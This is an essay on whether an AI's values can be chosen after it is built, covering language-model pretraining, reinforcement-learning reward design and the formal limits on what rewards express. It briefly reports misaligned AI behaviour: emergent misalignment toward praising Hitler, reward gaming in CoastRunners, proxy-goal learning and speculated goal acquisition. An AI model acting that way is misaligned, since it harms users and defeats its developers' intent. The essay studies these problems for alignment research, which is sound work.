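# Can the Choice of an AI's Values Be Postponed in Systems Not Built on Human Text?

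## Choosing values, instilling them, and what it takes to separate the two

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. It involves both value choice and instillation. Value choice means deciding which goals, principles or character a system should have, which is a matter for ethics and politics. Instillation is the technical work of making the system actually have the chosen values. If the two can be separated, engineers could build a highly capable system first and people could choose its values later, with more time and perhaps with more people having a say. Otherwise, whoever trains the system is already determining its values, even if no one has thought about them.

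In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) calls the optimistic answer the simple thesis. It holds that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people "load" any system of values they like later on. Some who hold this view also assume that the philosophical questions can therefore wait. The view is attractive because people continue to disagree about values, and a method that worked for any values would let the engineering go ahead before they resolve that disagreement.

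Gabriel doubts the thesis. He thinks the methods engineers use to build an agent may influence which values they can encode in it. For example, he says agents trained to maximise a reward seem to suit moral theories that judge acts by their results. He still keeps the thesis as a design principle. Developers might aim for "value-open design", technology compatible with a wide range of moral views, but they would have to do so deliberately, since nothing guarantees it.

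When Gabriel wrote this, his main case was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, because it seemed to him a particularly promising route to advanced AI. The most capable general systems since then have started instead from predicting human text, and the case against the simple thesis has changed accordingly.

### How a language model comes by its dispositions

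A language model is a neural network, which is to say a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its first and largest training stage is pretraining. Engineers gather an enormous body of text: books, web pages, forum threads, computer code. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then looks at the token that really did come next and nudges the weights so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the procedure drives down the quantity

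$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to it. Good and bad appear nowhere in this formula.

But people wrote the text, and what follows the words "I can't believe you" depends on who is writing. An angry customer will continue differently from a delighted grandmother or the villain of a thriller. To predict well, a network has to infer from a few lines what sort of person is writing and what that person would write next. By the end of pretraining, it can write as a huge range of characters, but it produces some far more readily than others because they are far more common in the text.

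Post-training is everything developers do to the network after pretraining. They usually begin by writing example conversations in which an assistant answers as they would like, and train the model to predict those answers. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, human raters or another model score them against written guidelines, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Post-training uses a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. On a common account, it therefore adds few new dispositions and mostly selects among existing ones, making one of the characters the model can already imitate more prominent and the others less so. Researchers dispute, however, how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from imitation.

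If that account is roughly right, developers have to choose an AI's character and instil it at the same time. Suppose they choose honesty. They train the network on examples of honest talk, which its weights already link to whatever else honest people do in the pretraining text. The network therefore picks up other traits along with honesty, and which ones it picks up depends on correlations nobody designed. A developer who learns that a trait brings something unwelcome with it has a reason to choose a different trait.

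The best-known evidence for such links is emergent misalignment. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to express admiration for Hitler and a wish to see humanity murdered. He attributes this to the training data, in which bad behaviour in one area goes with bad behaviour in others, so that a narrow lesson shifts the whole persona. The finding suggests that it may be hard to instil values one at a time. But the model was taught something bad, and the finding doesn't show how many unwanted changes would come from teaching it something good.

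One obvious way to postpone value choice even in a language model is to give the model no vision of the good and let its users supply the values through their instructions. Rob Wiblin, who conducts the 80,000 Hours interview, gives the argument for this approach that an AI with no preferences about how the world should be has no reason to seek power. MacAskill calls this a great argument and adds that if developers have carefully given a model no goals, any sign that it is pursuing one is a warning sign, whereas a model with a moral outlook that starts manipulating people might just be acting on the outlook they gave it.

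He is still unsure that the plan works, and the reason has to do with text. Nearly everyone who wrote the pretraining data had goals, so the model may end up with something like a "goal slot". Leave the slot empty and further training, or the model's own reflection, may fill it with a goal that nobody picked. He also suspects that a model trained to obey any order may take on the character of the people in the text who obey any order, and those people are psychopaths. MacAskill offers all of this as conjecture and says several times that the question is an empirical one. What is striking is how much of it leans on human writing. An agent that had never read a word would have no goal slot from that source and no literary psychopaths to resemble. (One of his reasons does carry over. Companies are building agents to work on longer and longer tasks, and such agents may acquire goals whatever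 they learned from.)

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that choosing an AI's values can't be separated from instilling them may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that there is no neutral stage at which to choose, because the training that makes a system competent enough for its values to matter also gives it some values. The weak claim is that some values are easier to instill than others, so whoever chooses them has to know what is feasible.

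The weak claim is hard to deny, and it holds in most kinds of engineering. An architect who ignores what steel can bear will draw buildings that fall down, but choosing a building and constructing it are still separate tasks. The weak claim also allows for delay, and may even favour it, since people will know more about feasibility in five years than they do now. The strong claim, if true, would refute the simple thesis, because postponing the choice would mean accepting whatever values the training data happened to produce.

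The claim that language models have "no neutral stage" is too blunt. A freshly pretrained model can continue a saint's sermon and a swindler's letter about equally well, and in that sense it isn't committed to either morality. But training that strengthens one character also shifts similar ones. The evidence from emergent misalignment supports the more moderate claim that pretraining leaves the choice of values open but determines, to a degree that nobody has measured well, which characters later training can bring out and what comes with each.

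In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) take a position closer to the weak claim. They define character as the stable behavioural dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations, such as how obedient, honest or altruistic it is. They think companies currently have wide latitude over an AI's character and can choose from a far more varied range of personalities than humans have. But they think the difficulty of alignment may depend on the target. A preference against AIs holding power might be easier to instil than a preference for some very specific outcome. Some targets might also tolerate more error, since a developer who aims for several independent safety traits, such as honesty, deference to humans and a short planning horizon, can miss one without catastrophe. They raise something close to the strong claim only in a footnote,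 as the possibility that pretraining data already steers models towards a small number of character types.

These are arguments more than findings. That part of the essay has only one empirical remark: alignment researchers have told MacAskill and Davidson that good character training helped models generalise in more aligned ways. If they are right, this looks like the same kind of generalisation as emergent misalignment, but toward better behaviour. However, the remark is hearsay, and the essay gives no numbers.

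MacAskill and Davidson's other point, which has little to do with neural networks, is that early choices about AI character may be path-dependent, meaning that they change the conditions under which people make later ones. The public has no firm expectations yet of how an AI should behave, and it will form them from the AIs it encounters. MacAskill and Davidson describe two outcomes that could each be stable. In one, users expect an AI to have ethical commitments and are horrified when it helps with something wrong. In the other, users see an AI as an extension of their own will and feel it should assist with anything legal, and companies build to that expectation. Regulation may then make either outcome harder to change. Employees also resist changing what they have always done, companies go on training with the data they have already collected, and each generation of AI systems helps to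 develop the next.

Most of this would also apply to a system that had never seen human text. People who lived with a household robot that planned using a model of physics would still form habits around it, and those who liked it as it was would lobby to keep it that way. An architecture that made it technically possible to choose a system's values late would therefore not be enough to make a late choice likely.

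MacAskill and Davidson invoke path-dependence to answer the objection that competition between companies and the wishes of users will erase whatever character developers pick today. Users can already get around a model's character with cleverly worded prompts or further training, and MacAskill and Davidson concede that such pressures considerably narrow the influence of early choices. Postponing the choice does little harm to the extent that a model's character is easy to overwrite, but developers are already choosing whatever part of it lasts.

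### The parts of a learning agent

Whether this problem is limited to language models depends on how other systems learn, and most of the alternatives are described in terms from reinforcement learning (RL). Following the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, Gabriel lists RL's core elements as a policy, a reward signal, a value function and a model of the environment. A warehouse robot can illustrate all four.

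The robot starts out moving more or less at random. Occasionally a movement brings a parcel nearer to its proper shelf, the reward goes up, and the training procedure makes similar movements more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning (RL), and the resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is the robot's policy. RL from scratch starts with random weights and uses no human text or demonstrations.

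The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happens. For the robot, it might assign plus 10 for a parcel on the right shelf, minus 1 for every minute and minus 50 for bumping into a person. The developers write this rule or train another network to assign the numbers instead, and this is the natural place to choose the values of this kind of agent.

The value function is the agent's own learned estimate of the reward still to come. A robot standing a metre from the right shelf with the parcel in its grip has earned nothing for it yet, but its value estimate should be close to 10. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with values in the moral sense. Written out, the value of a situation $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

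$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right]$$

that is, the average total reward the agent will collect if it starts from $s$ and behaves according to $\pi$. The factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given a situation and an action. A robot that brakes hard on a wet floor will slide half a metre whether it is delivering parcels or trying to knock people over, and a good world model will predict the slide in both cases. The reward $r$ appears in every term of the value function, but the world model's task doesn't involve it at all. This difference is much of the reason to hope that an AI's values can be chosen late.

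### Three meanings of "later" and four conditions

"Later on" in the simple thesis could refer to at least three moments. People might choose the target after the learning algorithm is designed but before training begins. They might choose it after general training, when the system has broad competence and lacks only a purpose. Or they might choose it, and change it, while the system is operating in the world. The differences are large in practice. Suppose a parliament wanted five years to deliberate while laboratories went on building. The freedom to choose before training would not help it, because the laboratories would be training systems during those five years. It would need to be able to set the target of a system that was already competent.

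For a choice made after the system has become competent to work, four things have to be true.

*Neutral learning* is the condition that acquiring competence does not itself give a system values. The worry about language models in the sections above is mainly that they may not meet this condition, and the strong claim of inseparability amounts to denying that the condition holds.

*Expressible target* is the condition that people can write the chosen value in the form the system accepts. A reward-trained agent accepts numbers, so someone has to turn the value into a rule that produces numbers. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. The score was easy to write down but poorly represented what the developers wanted.

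*Faithful uptake* requires that the system comes to pursue the value it was given and not a stand-in. This can fail even when the rule is good. If the right shelf in the training warehouse always had a lamp above it, the robot could earn every reward by learning to carry parcels to lamps, and nobody would notice until it moved to a building with different lighting.

*Late supply* is the condition that people can supply or replace the target after the system has learned its competence. It is the only one of the four conditions directly about time, and a system could satisfy the other three without it.

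Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The simple thesis, as Gabriel states it, requires all of them for whatever values people might like, which is a very demanding standard. Someone could reasonably want less, such as to settle a few broad constraints now and choose the rest later, or to postpone a choice among a dozen targets already known to work. The weak claim of inseparability, that expressible target and faithful uptake are easier to satisfy for some values than for others, is compatible with this more modest aim.

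How strict the conditions are also depends on when the values are chosen. Before training, the system has no competence, so neutral learning has nothing to rule out and late supply does not arise. During operation, late supply is harder to meet than in the laboratory, because the new target has to take effect while the system is already carrying out plans.

### An agent that learns to lose

A board game is about the easiest setting in which to test this. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, report that dropping all training on human games raised its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to above 5,000. So human examples are not necessary for very high skill, at least where the rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games.

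An agent of this type starts with the rules of the game and random weights. After each game it receives a reward of plus 1 for a win and minus 1 for a loss. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the reward but keeps the same network, training procedure and computers, the agent will learn to lose.

This follows from the definition of the algorithm. If $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the original rule, it earns $-J(\pi)$ under the flipped one. The ranking of all possible policies is reversed, so training now moves towards the policies that used to rank lowest. Playing well under the flipped rule still takes skill, provided the rules forbid resigning, because in self-play the opponent is also trying to lose. In chess problems called selfmates, for example, one side has to force an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate.

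Before training, then, the designers can choose any target that a program can compute from the finished game, such as winning, losing, drawing or winning by exactly one point. The same learning machinery works for any of these, so the choice can wait until the run starts. In that sense, the simple thesis is true of this agent.

Suppose instead that the agent has already become an expert at winning when the committee makes up its mind that it should lose. The tempting shortcut is to flip the sign of the trained value function and carry on. For a fixed way of playing this is legitimate, since

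$$V^\pi_{-R}(s) = -V^\pi_R(s)$$

and a player whose habits never change does exactly as well under one rule as it does badly under the other. But an agent with a new goal ought to change its habits, and the trained estimates assume that it won't.

In a simple example that ignores the opponent's replies, an agent chooses between two moves. Move A wins immediately. Move B leads to a second position, where the agent chooses between a winning move and a losing one. An agent trained to win rates both A and B at plus 1, because after B it would play the winning move. If the goal changes to losing and we only flip the signs, both moves are rated minus 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and half the time it will play A and win. The correct rating of B under the new goal is plus 1, because the agent can play B and then the losing move, so the flipped rating is off by the full width of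 the scale. The old goal affected both the sign of the original rating and the assumption about the agent's later moves, and flipping the signs corrects only the first.

To get an agent that is good at losing, the programmers have to train again. Starting from the old weights may well be quicker than starting from random ones, because the rules of the game are the same and some of what the network has learned, such as which stones are about to be captured, is useful for either goal. Retraining still takes time and money, however. The plain agent also can't switch goals halfway through a game, because it has no input through which it could receive a new one. The programmers could have built in a switch and trained the agent on both goals from the beginning, but they would have had to specify both goals before training started.

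The agent therefore fails late supply, and once training is over it also fails neutral learning, because the aim of winning shapes both its policy and its value function throughout. These failures are informative because the case is otherwise so favourable. A computer can calculate the reward without error, and the agent trains on the same game it will play, which leaves very little room for a stand-in for winning. For the same reasons, its success on expressible target and faithful uptake provides almost no evidence about harder settings. Even in a board game, some targets are hard to express, such as letting a discouraged beginner win without noticing the help.

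Language models have no counterpart to that minus sign. Putting one in front of the pretraining formula produces a network that gives low probability to whatever people write, so it generates gibberish rather than expressing the opposite morals. In RL from scratch, the values come from the reward function, a separate piece that a programmer can rewrite in a minute, whereas in pretraining they come from the data. Choosing a language model's values before training would therefore mean choosing the text, which raises the questions Gabriel asks about every method that learns values from human examples: whose behaviour the data should include, whether it should leave out people who are manifestly unethical, and who decides which people those are.

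### Who is building the alternatives

Several companies are now trying to build general AI that isn't based on predicting text, and two of them have each raised more than a billion dollars to do it.

Ineffable Intelligence is the London company of David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, in Europe's largest seed round ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. The British Business Bank, a state-owned investor that contributed $20 million, also puts the round at $1.1 billion. The company's stated mission is to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, by building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience.

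How far Ineffable will do without human data is less clear than the publicity suggests. Huang and Lin, whose venture capital firm Sequoia co-led the round, write that there will be no pretraining and no human data at all. The British government, in its April 2026 announcement *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, makes the milder claim that the systems learn by interacting with an environment "instead of being trained only on" existing data, which leaves room for some training on such data. A superlearner also trained on internet text would have the language model's difficulties again. Either way, the method needs a reward, and in Kahn's account of reinforcement learning, the person training the model establishes it.

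*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton, co-author of the textbook Gabriel relies on, left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his colleague Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the goal as an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) that can learn and plan on 20 watts of power. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is too big for any system to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep learning while it runs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the phrase "continual learning" redundant because all learning is continual. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his design for such an agent, a reinforcement learner with a world model in which every component keeps learning. An agent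 that never finishes training has no point "after general training" at which people could give it a target, so they would have to choose one before it starts or step in while it runs.

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is based in Paris and chaired by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) and Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) both give these figures. LeCun grants that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he does not expect them to reach real intelligence. His company is building world models instead. An agent would use a world model to predict the consequences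 of its actions and then plan a sequence of actions to accomplish a task, which AMI Labs says would be "subject to safety guardrails".

Of the three companies, AMI Labs emphasizes control most as a selling point. The Singapore Economic Development Board quotes LeCun as saying that its systems will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. This is a founder's forecast about systems still in development, but the idea behind it is serious, because a planner that keeps its task separate from its knowledge of the world looks much better placed to satisfy late supply than an agent trained entirely to win.

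As of December 2026, the strongest general AI systems are still language models, which their developers train further by reinforcement learning. No system of comparable breadth has learned without human text, so the evidence on whether such a system could be given its values late comes from theorems, games, simulated worlds and fairly small robots.

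## Which values a reward function can express

An agent that learns by RL from scratch gets its goal from a reward function. People can postpone choosing the agent's values, but they can only choose values that a reward function can express. Gabriel's argument against the simple thesis doesn't depend on human text, so it fully applies to these agents.

### Gabriel's argument from structure

Gabriel's argument runs roughly as follows:

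1. An RL agent learns to maximise the total reward it collects over time, in the face of uncertainty.
2. Consequentialist moral theories, which judge acts by their results, have the same structure. Act utilitarianism, for example, tells people to do whatever will create the greatest happiness for the greatest number.
3. Other moral theories have a different structure.
4. It is easier to align an agent with a theory whose structure it shares.
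5. So the method by which engineers build agents may influence which values they can encode.

He gives three examples of theories with a different structure. Satisficing theories require only that people have enough of certain goods. Theories of rights forbid doing certain things to a person, however much others would gain. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and to apply a hypothetical test to it, such as whether everyone could rationally will it as a universal law.

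A right, as Gabriel describes it, isn't supposed to be traded away for enough of something else, which makes rights hard to express in the warehouse robot's reward function. If knocking someone aside would let the robot deliver six more parcels, at 10 points each, it gains 60 points, loses 50 for the collision and goes ahead. The developers could raise the penalty to 5,000, but the robot would still knock someone aside to deliver more than 500 extra parcels, and it would also refuse any delivery with more than a 1 in 500 chance of a collision.

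Kantian theories raise a different difficulty. Gabriel argues that most artificial agents lacked the ability to reason about reasons, which is a lack of competence. More competent agents may have this ability, so this part of the argument is, if anything, a reason to choose an AI's values late.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and Gabriel says only that it seems likely. A resemblance between a moral theory and an algorithm doesn't establish what the algorithm can be made to do. Since 2020, several research groups have proved theorems about what rewards can express, which provide a better test.

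### The reward hypothesis

Many RL researchers have assumed that rewards can express anything. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If the hypothesis is true, a reward function could also express rights, though perhaps awkwardly.

The usual kind of reward is a Markov reward, a function $R(s,a)$ that depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$ (and in some versions on the next state). The state is the description of the situation that the agent works from. How the agent got there doesn't affect the reward unless the state records it.

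Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice might think of her task in any of three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- as a ranking of policies from better to worse
- as a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, such as a preference for reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps

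A reward function expresses the first kind of task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. For the other two kinds, the values of policies or the total rewards of trajectories must match Alice's order. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

### Two customers and two prices

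The smallest case has two states and two actions. Suppose a program runs a shop that serves two customers in turn, charging each either a low price ($a$) or a high price ($b$). The second customer comes whatever the first one paid. The owners accept either price but want both customers charged the same, so the policies $aa$ and $bb$ are acceptable and $ab$ and $ba$ are not.

Let $r_1$ be the reward for the price charged to the first customer and $r_2$ the reward for the price charged to the second. The value of charging $x$ and then $y$ is

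$$V(xy) = r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)$$

Adding up the values of the two fair policies gives

$$V(aa) + V(bb) = r_1(a) + r_1(b) + \gamma\,[\,r_2(a) + r_2(b)\,] = V(ab) + V(ba)$$

If both fair policies were worth more than both unfair ones, the sum on the left would be larger than the sum on the right. But the two sums are equal whatever numbers the owners pick, so no Markov reward expresses the rule.

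This is the reverse of the example that Abel and colleagues use, in which the agent has to take a different action in each state. They show that changing the discount factor doesn't help, and neither does letting the actions affect which state comes next. This is because, under a Markov reward, an agent can always get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing its action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. But every route from "always low" to "always high" goes through unequal treatment.

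In a blog post about the same work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

The shop's owners can easily fix this by recording the first price in the state. The second state then has two versions, "second customer, the first paid low" and "second customer, the first paid high". The owners give a reward of 1 when the second price matches the first and 0 when it doesn't. Each fair policy is then worth $\gamma$, and each unfair one is worth 0.

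But someone had to decide that the program would record what the first customer paid, and they probably would only if they already suspected that equal treatment might matter. Designing the state is therefore part of choosing the values. An agent with no record of its promises can't be rewarded for keeping them, so if a committee chooses promise-keeping five years later, the engineers will have ruled it out without meaning to.

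The owners could also take a simpler approach and reward the low price every time, rather than fairness itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any single policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A program that learned perfectly would charge both customers the low price and so treat them equally.

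But training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward's ranking of the other policies matters too. With a reward of 1 for each low price and almost no discounting, $aa$ is worth about 2, the unfair policies about 1 and $bb$ nothing. During training, this reward favors discrimination over charging everybody the high price, which is the reverse of what the owners wanted. For this reason, Skalse and Abate require a reward to get the whole ranking right. Most of the impossibility results in this area rely on this demanding standard or something close to it.

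To test how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets could not be expressed, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. This suggests that the shop is not a rare exception, but random sets of policies aren't much like human values, so we can't conclude much about ethics from the shares themselves.

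They also found an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function if one exists and reports failure if none does. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the input. However, the input includes the task, which might be a ranking of every policy, and an environment with just ten states and four actions has more than a million policies. Alice also needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

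### Which preferences fit

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a set of preferences has to be like for a Markov reward to represent it. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. On their interpretation of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and they have a formal version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

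- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which of them is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, is new. It amounts to requiring that the utility $u$ of a history that begins with an experience $t$ and continues with $h$ has the form

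$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same experience in front of two continuations can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The shop owners' preferences break this axiom. After a low first price, they prefer a low second price, and after a high first price, they prefer a high one.

Some moral views violate the other axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note that completeness rules out the view that values such as happiness and justice are sometimes incomparable. Incomparable values have no ranking at all, which is different from being equally good. A designer who held this view might want the agent to stop and ask when the two conflict. The designer can arrange this, but only by assigning a numerical value to asking.

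Limits on harm can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the daily chance of an injury at or below 1%. The careful plan delivers 50 parcels with a 1% chance of an injury, and the fast plan delivers 100 with a 2% chance, so the firm has to prefer the careful plan. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the van goes out. The careful plan then averages 25 parcels and a 0.5% chance of an injury, and the fast plan averages 50 parcels and a 1% chance. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers the fast plan. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals with constraints on expected totals don't always satisfy their axioms.

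Anyone who believes in rights might be uneasy about this firm too, because the coin toss makes the fast plan permissible without making pedestrians any safer on the days the van is on the road. So the axiom may expose a fault in this way of writing down a right, as well as a limit of reward functions.

### Several people, risk and keeping options open

The result that bears most directly on Gabriel's argument concerns multiple objectives. Suppose $J_1, \dots, J_k$ measure how well each of $k$ people can expect to do under a given policy, and that designers want to combine these into one ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can express the combined ranking only if it corresponds to a weighted sum

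$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward that measures how person $i$ is doing. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out ranking policies by how the worst-off person does, by how many people reach an acceptable level, or by one person's interests first with the others' used only to break ties. It also rules out maximising one quantity while keeping another above a floor. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which shows that, under certain conditions, a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

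So Gabriel was right that the format favours some moral theories, but the dividing line is slightly different. A Markov reward suits theories that add values up. A consequentialist who cares most about the worst-off person judges acts entirely by their results but still can't use one, while a simple rule against lying can be expressed as a fixed penalty for each lie, as long as the designers accept how that penalty trades off against other rewards. A reward can also cover many values. As *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and if their weights depend on the context, designers can include the context in the state.

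Skalse and Abate's second class of tasks involves risk aversion. Someone might reasonably prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying to the total reward a curve that flattens as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that, for the discount factors people use in practice, no other Markov reward function reproduces such a curve across all conceivable trajectories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which the state may not record.

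Their third class, modal tasks, concerns what an agent *could* do, such as an instruction that it should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. Many safety rules have this form, including rules against causing irreversible side effects. For any one known environment, designers can express the return instruction as an ordinary reward by listing the states from which return is possible. No single reward can express a modal task in every environment, unless the modal part of the task made no difference to begin with.

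Skalse and Abate think this defeats the purpose, since RL is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. The result is less discouraging for someone who wants to choose values late. Before training, no one may know which states the agent can come back from, but a competent agent with a good world model could work that out. A rule about keeping options open may therefore be easier to write down after training than before.

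### Ways around the limits

**A richer state.** Adding information to the state, which worked for the shop, works very generally. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the everyday examples of rewarding an agent for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it, and for serving food only with washed hands. In both cases the designers can add the missing fact to the state, and the paper also describes algorithms that let an agent learn what to keep track of. For risk, adding a running total is enough. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this total a stock and uses it to optimise curved utilities and to trade off constraint violations against reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that the same approach allows goals such as keeping a total within a range.

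At the extreme, the state could include everything that has happened to the agent. If the preferences satisfy the first four axioms, the designers can set the reward for each new experience to the change in utility it brings, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But with ten possible experiences at each step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of twenty steps, and an agent will never see most of them. In practice, the designers therefore have to choose which facts to keep in the state.

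**Constrained optimisation.** Instead of choosing a penalty for harm, designers can set a limit and let the training procedure find the penalty. A common method maximises

$$J_0(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,J_1(\pi) - c\,]$$

where $J_0$ is the main objective, $J_1$ the expected harm and $c$ the limit. The procedure raises $\lambda$ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. At each moment the agent is training on an ordinary weighted sum, but nobody has to fix the exchange rate in advance. Gabriel regards constrained optimisation as perhaps the most promising way to encode rights. He has two reservations: designers have to specify the constraints fully beforehand, and the agents tend to respect them only approximately. Work on such methods continues. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), for instance,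 includes a penalised form of safety constraints among the objectives it considers.

**Vector rewards.** Designers can also give the agent several rewards and require each total to reach a floor. This solves the shop example without any memory. The first reward is +1 for charging the first customer the high price and −1 for charging it to the second, and the second reward is the reverse. If we ignore discounting, both totals are zero when the prices match and one is negative when they don't, so a floor of zero on each picks out exactly the two fair policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any collection of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can do this.

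The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a program that tosses a coin for each customer also passes the test. It averages zero on both rewards, yet it charges the two customers different prices half the time.

**Quantilizers.** Satisficing can mean that people should have enough of something. This is often easy to express, for example by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever a person has enough food and 0 otherwise. But the agent still maximises its expected reward, so it may stockpile absurd quantities of food to cut the chance of a shortage from one in a million to one in a billion. Designers may instead want an agent that doesn't try so hard to maximise its reward.

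Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, proposed quantilizers for this purpose. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of ordinary plans with a probability for each. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. If one in a thousand ordinary plans is a hidden disaster, at most one in a hundred of the quantilizer's choices will be, because choosing from only a tenth of the plans can multiply the risk by at most ten. A maximiser has no such bound, and if the disastrous plan scores highest, it will choose that plan every time.

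The guarantee depends on how harmless the base distribution is, and the obvious source of ordinary, mostly harmless behaviour is people. An agent that has learned from scratch has no human behaviour to draw on. Its designers could use random movements instead, but even the best tenth of those would not be good enough to run a warehouse. Quantilizers therefore relax the demand to maximise partly by reintroducing human data.

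### How much this restricts a late choice

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, several kinds of multi-objective reward and a logic with operators such as "always" and "until". They found none that was both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. The logic, for example, suits rules well, but it can't rank three deterministic policies from best to worst in an environment without chance, because a trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formats are intractable in general, though they didn't study this systematically.

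I still think the theorems mostly restrict how people can write a value, and seldom which values they can express. Equal treatment, caution, care for the worst off and respect for limits all have some workable version. But most of the repairs have to be in place before training starts. Unlike a new reward function, a new entry in the state changes what the agent's network takes in, and a floor or a limit may need a different training algorithm. People who choose values late therefore inherit a state and an algorithm from people who saw them only as engineering decisions.

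Developers could prepare for this by recording more of the past than the current target requires, keeping several reward channels separate instead of adding them up, and using algorithms that accept limits. This would be one concrete form of Gabriel's value-open design. But these measures make learning slower or more complicated, and a company in a hurry has little reason to adopt them for the sake of a committee that will choose the values later.

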